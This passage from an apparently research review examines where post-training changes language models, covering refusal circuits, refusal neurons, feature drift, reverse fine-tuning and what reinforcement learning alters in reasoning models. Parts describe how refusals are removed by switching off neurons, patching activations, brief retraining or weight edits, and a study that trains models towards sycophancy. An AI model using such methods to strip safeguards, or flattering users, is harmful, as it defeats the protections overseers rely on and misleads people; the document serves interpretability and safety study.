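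The MLPs' contribution, summed over layers, rose after post-training in all 18 pairs, and attention's rose in 12. The MLPs also became more specific to refusal. They pushed towards refusal words about 1.1 times as strongly as towards comparable sets of other words in base models, and 4.2 times as strongly in chat models. The change appeared to be mostly in the late layers, as the median share of the MLPs' positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

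That last result depends heavily on the response setting. In the main comparison, the chat models received their template and the base models received plain text. In a control on six of the pairs, both models received the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and were measured at the final colon.

| Pair | MLP contribution, base | MLP contribution, chat | Share from last quarter, base | Share from last quarter, chat |
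|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The MLPs' contribution grew in every pair, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B, and it became more concentrated in the last quarter of the layers in only two pairs. Post-training therefore reliably increases the MLPs' contribution, but much of the shift towards the last layers appears only when the chat model runs with its template, as does much of the delay in settling that Zhou reports.

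The measure R also favours late layers because, like the logit lens, it can miss a decision that a middle layer stores in another format. The study repeated its analysis with other lists of refusal words, but always with the same kind of readout. This bias matters more for the claim that refusal comes from late MLPs than for the comparison between a base model and its chat version, since it affects both models.

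Interventions give firmer evidence that the two steps are connected. In one experiment, researchers copied attention outputs at selected layers from the run for a harmful request into the run for a matched harmless request. This raised Gemma-4-12B's refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. Also resetting selected downstream MLPs to their original outputs brought refusals back down to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding numbers were 11, 39 and 14.

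Another control experiment reset either the MLPs or the attention in the same later layers. Resetting the MLPs removed 27% of the change in R in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B. Resetting attention removed 19% in Gemma and made the change larger in the other two. In Llama, the copied attention outputs came from layers 10 to 17 and the reset MLPs were in layers 22 and 23, so a signal from the middle layers passed through MLPs about 70% of the way through the model.

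The evidence for this link is weaker in some models. In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, resetting the selected MLPs removed less than a fifth of the effect. In Gemma-4-12B, resetting randomly chosen later MLPs worked almost as well as resetting the selected ones, which suggests that many layers share the work. The experiments traced refusal only in chat models, so they don't establish which links post-training created.

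When a chat model wrongly refused a harmless request, the harmfulness signal in its attention outputs was higher than for similar requests it answered, though still lower than for harmful ones. Because this signal appears before any late edit, the difference also suggests that these errors don't arise only in the late layers.

### Refusal neurons that were already there

A stronger contribution from the MLPs doesn't necessarily mean that post-training changed their weights, because an MLP's output also depends on its input. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied this question in *Perturbation Probing* by looking at *neurons*, the units of an MLP. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity.

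In the chat model Qwen3-4B, 50 neurons identified out of about 350,000 have an outsized effect on how far refusal openings score above compliant ones. All 50 are in the last fifth of the layers. Copying the activity of these neurons from harmful requests into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

These neurons are about the closest thing to a compact late mechanism in the research on refusal, but it isn't clear that they decide whether the model refuses. When Liu and colleagues switched them off, the form of the reply changed for 80% of 520 harmful requests, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. The model complied with only three requests, each time with disclaimers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control a refusal template layered over more robust behaviour.

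In a smaller test in the same paper, 12 of 14 refusals were counted as having turned into compliance. Only the first 60 tokens were judged, so warnings may have been counted as compliance, but the paper does not reconcile the two results. The pattern also doesn't hold in other models. The same intervention reduced the lead of refusal openings by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

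Liu and colleagues then compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training. Every change above their detection threshold was in the attention matrices, and none was in the 50 late refusal neurons they had identified. In the base model, the average logit of refusal openings was already about 4 higher than that of compliant openings, and post-training raised the difference to about 16. In their interpretation, post-training changed attention so that it sends a stronger signal to neurons that were already there.

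If a group of neurons adds 4 logits to refusal openings and a change in its input makes every neuron four times as active, the group adds 16 logits with the same weights. The matched comparison in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* included the same pair of models, and in that pair the MLPs' contribution tripled, from 4.9 to 14.7. Together, the two papers suggest that these MLPs contribute more to refusal because their input is different.

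This evidence calls for caution because post-training can spread many small changes over the MLPs, each below the threshold, and together they could have a large effect. In Zhou's experiments, swapping the late MLPs between the two versions of the related Qwen 3 4B changed how early the model settled more than the same swap did in any other family, so the two versions' MLPs must differ. The base model's lead of 4 logits is also hard to interpret, because "I" counts as a refusal opening but begins many other sentences.

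Choosing among the three readings depends on where attention changed, but Liu and colleagues don't break their result down by depth. If the changes are in the early and middle layers, refusal in Qwen2.5-7B is an upstream change expressed by late neurons already in the base model, whereas changes just below those neurons would make it a late rerouting. Swapping late layers, as Zhou did, and scoring the results on refusal openings would help settle this.

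### Reused features and new ones

Another way to find what post-training added is to check whether the chat model's states contain anything that the base model's did not. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders only on base models and tested how well they reconstructed the states of the corresponding chat models. Across six pairs, at three depths in each, reconstruction was only about 7% to 8% worse than for the base models on web text. Most of this loss appeared when the base models processed conversations instead of web text, and switching to the chat models' states added only 2% or 3%.

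Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two versions' states clearly differed, to rule out that the old dictionary worked only because the states were almost identical. On these tokens, the dictionary still described the chat model's states fairly well, but with different features active. The researchers call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features switch on.

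They tested refusal at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 dictionary features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them into the best approximation of the refusal direction. Adding this approximation made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model produced refusals less than 5% of the time. Only five features appeared in both sets.

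So features that the base model learned without any safety training are enough to steer refusal, once the chat model applies different ones to harmful requests. But the approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest may be weaker base-model features or something new, and Galichin and colleagues can't tell which.

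The shared dictionary of a crosscoder, which Zhou also used, addresses this more directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that post-training often did not create the features that have a vector in the chat model but none in the base model. The standard training method penalises the length of each feature's vectors, so it can shrink a weak base-model vector to exactly zero. It can also describe the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features were artefacts of these two kinds.

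A training method that keeps only the most active features, instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem and still found chat-specific features. One responds to requests for dangerous instructions but not to prejudiced remarks, and another does the reverse. Others respond when a user states something false or asks about the model's emotions.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from feature drift, in which an old feature now responds to different text. Both papers studied a middle layer of the same small model and found chat-model features there that affect the output. Whether the features are new or drifted, these changes are in place about halfway through the model's layers, before a late override would begin.

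### The first few words of a refusal

Refusal is also concentrated early in the reply, where the first token nearly determines whether the model refuses. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, whether refusal openings were the most likely first tokens correctly predicted if the model would refuse for 94% to 100% of harmful requests. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but", a base model would probably continue it as a refusal too, so safety training has little to change in later tokens.

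Models that reason before they answer show the same concentration. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* followed six Qwen models through their reasoning. Harmfulness remained readable throughout, but the MLPs' push towards refusal words was weak at the points sampled during the reasoning and jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the median there was 13.9. The jump shows when the model writes a refusal, but it is weak evidence of when the model decides to refuse. The next word during reasoning is rarely "Sorry", so a measure based on refusal openings would stay low even if the reasoning had already concluded that the model should decline.

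Minder and colleagues also found the concentration in ordinary conversations, and their method shows why position in the reply should not be confused with depth in layers. They ran the base model's state from a middle layer through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the output with the intact chat model's. This is one of Zhou's two hybrids, measured over whole replies. The outputs diverged more than three times as much over the first nine tokens they scored as over the full reply, which confirms an earlier finding by Qi and others that base and chat models differ most at the start of a reply.

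This hybrid contained all of the chat model's late layers, yet it diverged most from the chat model on the opening tokens of the reply, which suggests that the late layers alone do not produce those openings. Supplying the crosscoder's description of the chat model's middle-layer state removed 78% of the divergence on those tokens, compared with 59% over the full reply.

Much of the missing information is at the template tokens. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. One test used the chat model's middle-layer state at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features did. These figures come from general conversations, so they may differ for refusals. But a change largely confined to the first words of a reply can still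 depend on middle-layer states computed before the model wrote any of those words.

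## What undoing fine-tuning reveals

Researchers can try to reverse the changes post-training makes, however those changes are spread over the layers. If a little further training brings back what the base model did, post-training probably left that ability intact. Similarly, a person who relearns a forgotten poem in a tenth of the original time must have retained part of it. But a network can learn almost any simple behaviour with enough training, so fast recovery is evidence of a retained ability only if a model that never had the ability needs longer to acquire it.

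### Wrappers around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues made this comparison with small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, a tool that writes a chosen algorithm directly into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

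In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count several letters, above all "a", and then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. They call this kind of added step a *wrapper*. A model with a wrapper computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is a small transformation.

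In several tests, the old ability was still in place after fine-tuning. A linear probe could usually read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's layers much as it could before fine-tuning. In models that had seen almost no examples of counting b's in pretraining, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on b's. The deletion worked when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate.

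Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again, a procedure they call *reverse fine-tuning*. The models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of examples with "b", but needed about 3,000 steps if it had included almost none. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's.

The fastest recoveries came from models that could already count b's, so fine-tuning only had to favour one existing ability over another. Where the pruning test found a wrapper, retraining saved only about a third of the steps. The data also contained a shortcut, which made a wrapper more likely. In the Tracr models, attention did change when the shortcut was absent and the learning rate was higher.

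A more realistic test used models trained on simple English stories. Fine-tuning discouraged plot twists, and reverse fine-tuning then encouraged them again. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in the first 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% in those steps, though it had caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, since the control's loss never fell as low as that of the models that had once learned to write twists.

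Narrow tasks like these may be poor stand-ins for chat training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one peculiarity, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. Fine-tuning changed their middle-layer states in a way that revealed its subject, even on unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this trace. Chat training covers many subjects at once, so it may not leave a compact addition that someone could find and delete.

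### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same kind of persistence in a full-sized language model. They studied *entity tracking*, which means keeping track of which object is where. A prompt might place an apple in Box F, a computer in Box Q, and other objects in five other boxes, then end with "Box F contains the". The base model LLaMA-7B completed 66% of such prompts correctly, while guessing would get 14%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82% right.

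Prakash and colleagues identified a *circuit* (a set of components that together perform the task) of 72 attention heads in the base model. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%. Some heads in the circuit detect the correct object's position in the prompt, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to look up the object.

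In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone reached 73% and 72%, more than the whole base model. A new search in these models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which contained most of the original heads and served the same functions. Fine-tuning had strengthened and extended the existing method without replacing it.

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of individual groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Copying only the last group's outputs raised the base model to the fine-tuned level. A prominent head in this group is in layer 21 of 32, so the gain is available about two thirds of the way through the model. But these outputs also include any improvement made by earlier layers. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably, so part of the gain probably began in earlier layers.

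The only chat model in the study, Vicuna-7B, scored 67%, almost the same as the base model, and the original circuit accounted for 97% of that score. This shows that a mechanism from the base model can remain in use after chat training, but the study's evidence that fine-tuning strengthens the mechanism comes from training on arithmetic.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found similar persistence in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models when the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned. The attention heads most involved in resolving the conflict were mostly in the upper half of the layers, both before and after instruction tuning, and their median depth moved by at most two layers. Tuning changed the strength of these heads and some of the connections between them.

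### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general reason why post-training is easy to undo in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a trained model as a compressor of all its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it. The model's capacity is limited, so it compresses the data best overall by prioritizing the largest dataset.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller post-training data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. As the amount of new data grows, Ji and colleagues derive

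dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl )

where l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, k is the size of D₁ relative to D₂, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, new training should damage what the model learned in post-training on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and the smaller dataset is the softer spring. They call the tendency to return to the pretraining distribution *elasticity*.

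The derivation assumes the model learned all three datasets together, but real training takes them one after another, and the order can affect what a model forgets. The formula also predicts that the fit to both datasets gets worse, so it implies a rapid loss of post-training, which is not quite the same as a return to the base model.

Ji and colleagues tested whether models move more easily towards the base model than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones. Training towards the earlier checkpoint gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions used different text, and the earlier checkpoints' text may have been easier to predict.

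In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but their sentiment scores fell faster once the negative training began, and levelled off lower. A small amount of further training can likewise undo much of a model's safety training.

The fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters were compared) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). After the steep fall, these models changed more slowly. Both trends fit the theory, although each comes from three sizes or checkpoints in one model family. The experiment also measured the text's sentiment, not its similarity to what the base model would write. Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write negatively, which a base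 model does only some of the time.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested more directly whether such a reversal leads back to the base model. It trained models on one dataset, then reversed their behaviour until their scores matched the starting point. The models still gave the first dataset a higher probability than the base model did. Those with more training on it tended to give it a higher probability and relearned the behaviour faster. A model can therefore match the base model on a test and still carry traces of its earlier training.

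### Base-like text from a reasoning model

In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris attempted a much broader reversal. OpenAI had just released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, but not those of its base model. Morris reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small update should be enough to make it write like a base model again. The update he trained on ordinary web text had only 0.3% as many weights as the model.

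The resulting model continues a prompt instead of answering it. In an example from the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base* (jxm), it follows "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, beginning with one about the president of Peru. In VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model* (2025), Morris says he recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but does not claim to have recovered its weights.

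Without the original base model, nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error. A model trained on web text would produce web-like text whether it had returned to its old distribution or learned a new imitation of one. Morris also got the model to reproduce passages from three of the six books he tried. The small update is unlikely to have taught it these, so they probably come from pretraining. They show that memorised text survived post-training, but not that the original probabilities came back.

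Some effects of post-training also remained. The model sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a conversation, though some base models do this too. Stronger evidence is that it can still carry out reasoning tasks in its original chat format, with some loss of quality. The update therefore seems mainly to have changed how the model continues plain text, leaving much of the assistant behavior intact. Applying the same procedure to a chat model with a public base version would allow a direct comparison between the recovered model's distribution and the original base model's. VentureBeat reports that Morris planned to continue with models such as Qwen's.

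### Turning post-training down

Post-training can also be reversed by degrees, without any further training. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, used a method called *partial adaptation*, which subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's and adds back only a fraction λ of the difference:

W(λ) = W_base + λ (W_chat − W_base)

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the chat model at λ = 1. İrsoy and colleagues varied λ in steps of one eighth for 18 pairs of models. They tested the mixtures on 21 language tasks, such as classifying texts and extracting answers, with a few solved examples in each prompt. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares replies to open-ended requests with GPT-4's. The table shows six of the pairs.

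| Pair | Task score, base | Task score, chat | Best task score | λ for best score | Change in AlpacaEval win rate from chat model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
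| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

The best task score was always at a λ below 1, and in 17 of the 18 pairs a mixture beat both the base and the chat model. The gains were at most 2.5 points, and İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ from the same scores, which exaggerates small gains a little. Lowering λ also made replies to open-ended requests worse, though only very slightly for several large models. At λ = 0.625, Llama-2 70B kept at least 99% of its AlpacaEval win rate and improved on the tasks by 5.9% relative to the chat model.

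İrsoy and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages long, conversational replies, which hurt performance on tasks that need a short, exact answer. If that were its only effect, scaling back the post-training update should at most have restored the base model's score. The mixtures scored higher, so part of the update probably helps with these tasks while another part hurts. Averaging the weights of two related models may also raise scores by itself.

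Because λ scales the update in every layer at once, these results don't show which layers cause the gain or the loss. Using a separate λ for the late layers would be a simple way to find out.

### Why easy reversal does not reveal depth

Research on forgetting in models shows that a change can be quick to undo and still begin in the lowest layers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they began training it on 20,000 new people, its first-token accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

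The model still had the facts. Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even at the end of the training on new people. This is much stronger evidence of preserved knowledge than recovery on the retrained questions would be, because the retraining did not include the tested answers.

They traced the disruption to the bottom layers, including the table that turns input tokens into vectors. The shifts in the model's states began there and spread upwards. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. In contrast, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), which builds on this work, places the damage in the link between the model's internal states and its output layer.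 Under both explanations, the old behaviour should be easy to recover, so recovering it doesn't show which is correct.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how a change can resemble a late override without being one. They taught a transformer facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on those facts, and later declined slowly.

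For each old fact a, they split the change in the logits since the start of the new training into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here c(t) is the average change for all of the first group's facts of the same type, such as home towns, and v_a(t) is specific to each fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline. In effect, the new training had given the new answers the same bonus for every person, hiding predictions that were otherwise intact. A fixed late override would look the same in the output, but this bonus came mostly from changes to the attention weights that write into the residual stream, and the output matrix didn't need to change to produce it.

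Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary base model. They largely reversed it by removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix in every layer, while removing random directions had no effect. The later decline seems to be real loss, which suggests that training erased some information even though most facts recover quickly.

Morris's update also acts at three depths, from about a third of the way up the stack to the last layer. Its success would not show that post-training's changes are in the late layers. Similarly, adding a single vector can cause refusal, but this doesn't show that the model computes refusal at the layer where the vector is added. The update also contains around 60 million numbers, which is not a small amount of information.

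Experiments that compare layers directly suggest that lower layers matter too. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found that preference training on Llama-3.1-8B helped little when restricted to the top layers but substantially when restricted to the bottom layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found that, across many fine-tuned models, weight changes about 60% of the way up best predicted improved accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it is not evidence of a special role for the last few layers. Jain and colleagues did often find wrappers in the latter half of their models, but they located them by searching for the components responsible, not from the speed of recovery.

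### The objection to a detachable filter

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF produce a different model, because they change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. It also argues that the model was not neutral before post-training, because pretraining data already carry the norms, biases and omissions of the people who wrote and selected them. Both points count against the picture that results like these encourage, in which post-training is a filter that someone could remove from a neutral core.

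The point about neutrality is stronger, because even a perfect reversal would restore a model shaped by its web text. The point about shared weights is less conclusive, because a change can use the same weights and still be separable. Jain and colleagues removed a wrapper by deleting a few neurons, and subtracting İrsoy's full weight difference restores the base model exactly. Each change has to be tested to see whether it can be removed cleanly without access to the base model.

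Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with open weights that avoids politically sensitive subjects. Part of this censorship is a separate filter on the company's servers, which checks prompts and replies in the official app and can interrupt or overwrite an answer. The rest is in the weights and remains when someone runs the model elsewhere. Independent groups have reduced the political refusals by training the model further or editing its weights, and they report that it kept most of its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship in the weights is a substantial part of what the model learned, but that others can partly edit it. He therefore recommends comparing models before and after fine-tuning with any outside filters held constant, and checking for lost abilities as well as changed refusals.

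## What reinforcement learning changes in a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and they learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If any kind of post-training makes the late layers do more computation, this is a likely candidate, because a program checks the final answer and a change of tone alone does not raise the reward.

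Many developers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula for the *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces solution i:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

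If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer. If all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs solutions that the model already finds sometimes, but it could change any layer to make them more frequent.

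### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the internal changes during a GRPO run on mathematics problems. They used sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries that also appear in the refusal studies. A separate dictionary for each checkpoint would number its features arbitrarily, so nobody could tell which feature had grown. They therefore pooled the states from 13 checkpoints, from the starting model to step 600, and trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on all of them. With this dictionary frozen, the *drift* of a feature f is

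Δ_f = (mean activity of f after training) − (mean activity of f before training)

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. It was already instruction-tuned, so the results concern what reinforcement learning adds to a small chat model. Du and colleagues also trained dictionaries at other depths and recorded the largest drift at each depth.

| Layer | Largest drift of any feature |
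|---|---|
| 6 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 24 | 0.032 |
| 27 | 0.060 |

Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a focused change near the output. They scaled the states before training the dictionaries, so the larger size of late states should not account for the rise in drift. But a change made in a middle layer can still grow through later layers. They also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, where the late state largely encodes how the reply will begin. The ordering of the layers is more reliable than the drift values, because another table in the paper lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, presumably on a different scale.

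At layer 27, the features that grew most respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that shrank respond to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting phrases. About 86% of the growth happened in the first 50 training steps. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) describes a similar division by depth in reasoning models, where topic words stand out around layer 20 and words that organise the reasoning around layer 30.

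### More right answers or better packaging

The reward in this experiment required the right number inside an answer tag or a box, so a right answer without this wrapper earned nothing. Du and colleagues therefore scored the replies in three ways. *Strict* accuracy counts only right answers in the wrapper, *lenient* accuracy counts right answers with or without it, and the *tag rate* is the share of replies with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right.

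They then took the features that had grown and added their directions to the untrained model's residual stream at layer 27. The table shows the most effective strength.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before reinforcement learning, with added features | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

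Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. If lenient accuracy had stayed at 0.275, the higher tag rate alone would have raised this product from 0.025 to 0.147, so most of the gain in strict accuracy required no more correct answers. The scores are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test of 120 problems, in which case the rise in lenient accuracy after training is four problems.

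The added vector is the same for every token and every problem, and it enters just before the output. This part of the training gain is an override in nearly the literal sense. (The paper's abstract says that the added features recover about 80% of the gain, but by this table they recover slightly more than all of it.)

Lenient accuracy hardly changed in the first run, which levelled off because its learning rate was scheduled to fall. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 at the start to 0.408, and the tag rate reached 0.983. The starting scores match the untrained model better than the end of the first run, but this makes little difference to the comparison of lenient accuracy. The gain is 13 more right answers on 120 problems. This suggests that the model's reasoning improved, but it isn't a precise estimate of how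 much.

They also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these from a trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by at most 0.008. Forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the untrained model raised accuracy by only 0.06, while training raised it by about 0.34. The features stay active as the solution proceeds in the trained model but fade in the untrained one. A constant late-layer edit can supply the formatting but very little of the arithmetic, because the arithmetic depends on what the model is working on at each point.

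How much reinforcement learning improves a model beyond formatting also depends on how hard the test is. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, still far below the trained model's 61.4%.

These are small models and short runs by current standards. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, formatting features also grew most, but the experiments that removed features were inconclusive.

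### Moved structures and reused ones

A training method could build a new internal structure for a behaviour or change how the model uses an existing one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, give this distinction a geometric definition. They approximate the probability of a behaviour as

P(behaviour) ≈ σ( β · (z + τ) ), with z = Uᵀφ

Here φ lists the activities of selected MLP neurons, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The matrix U, called a *chart*, picks out the few directions along which these activities vary most. The coordinates z locate a state on the chart, β sets how strongly each coordinate affects the behaviour, and τ shifts the threshold. Training *rewrites* the behaviour if it changes U, and *reweights* it if U stays fixed but β, τ or the states' positions on the chart change.

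To measure movement, Wang and colleagues compare two charts with r directions each:

S = (1/r) · ‖U_aᵀ U_b‖²

S is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two charts, so it is 1 if they span the same directions and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues first built charts for repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The charts were compact, and those for sycophancy partly corresponded across models. But the team compared training methods only on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to show more or less of each behaviour, then compared the resulting charts with the base model's.

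| Training | More repetition | Less repetition | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.939 |

The average angle from the base chart was 25° after supervised fine-tuning and under 8° after direct preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite, while training on rewards mainly reweights.

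That is a broad conclusion to draw from this comparison. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse replies, whereas GRPO rewards solutions that the model has just written, so the result may not extend to reasoning models. The preference-trained models may also simply have changed less. On the paper's two behaviour scores, the model trained towards sycophancy got 0.370 and 0.474, and the one trained away from it got 0.342 and 0.436. With supervised fine-tuning, the model trained towards sycophancy got 0.886 and 0.646, and the one trained away from it got 0.442 and 0.330. It is not surprising that the chart barely changed if preference training in opposite directions gave nearly the same behaviour.

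"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for the fine-tuned models, because their base charts still separated cases with the behaviour from cases without it 81% to 97% as well as the new charts did.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a much larger change in an actual GRPO model. Nabi gave 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions to Qwen3-0.6B and to a public GRPO-trained version of it, then computed the direction between the two groups' average states in each layer, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 and was lowest, at 0.17, around the middle of the 28 layers. A cosine of 0.453 corresponds to an S of only about 0.2, far below any value in the table. A classifier fitted to either model could still tell the two kinds of question apart almost perfectly.

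The states also moved further apart with depth, similar to the drift that Du and colleagues measured. Their average cosine distance rose from 0.013 at layer 1 to 0.511 at layer 28. But the direction that separates reasoning from recall turned most in the middle layers, not at the end.

Nabi's result has weaknesses. Someone else trained the GRPO model, so other differences in training could have contributed to the shift in direction. Vocabulary alone separates the two kinds of question nearly as well as the internal states do, so the direction may track topic more than reasoning. Several directions can also separate the groups equally well. Within the untrained model, two methods of finding the direction agreed with a cosine of only about 0.73 at their worst layer. Part of the shift may therefore be estimation noise, though noise probably doesn't explain a cosine as low as 0.17.

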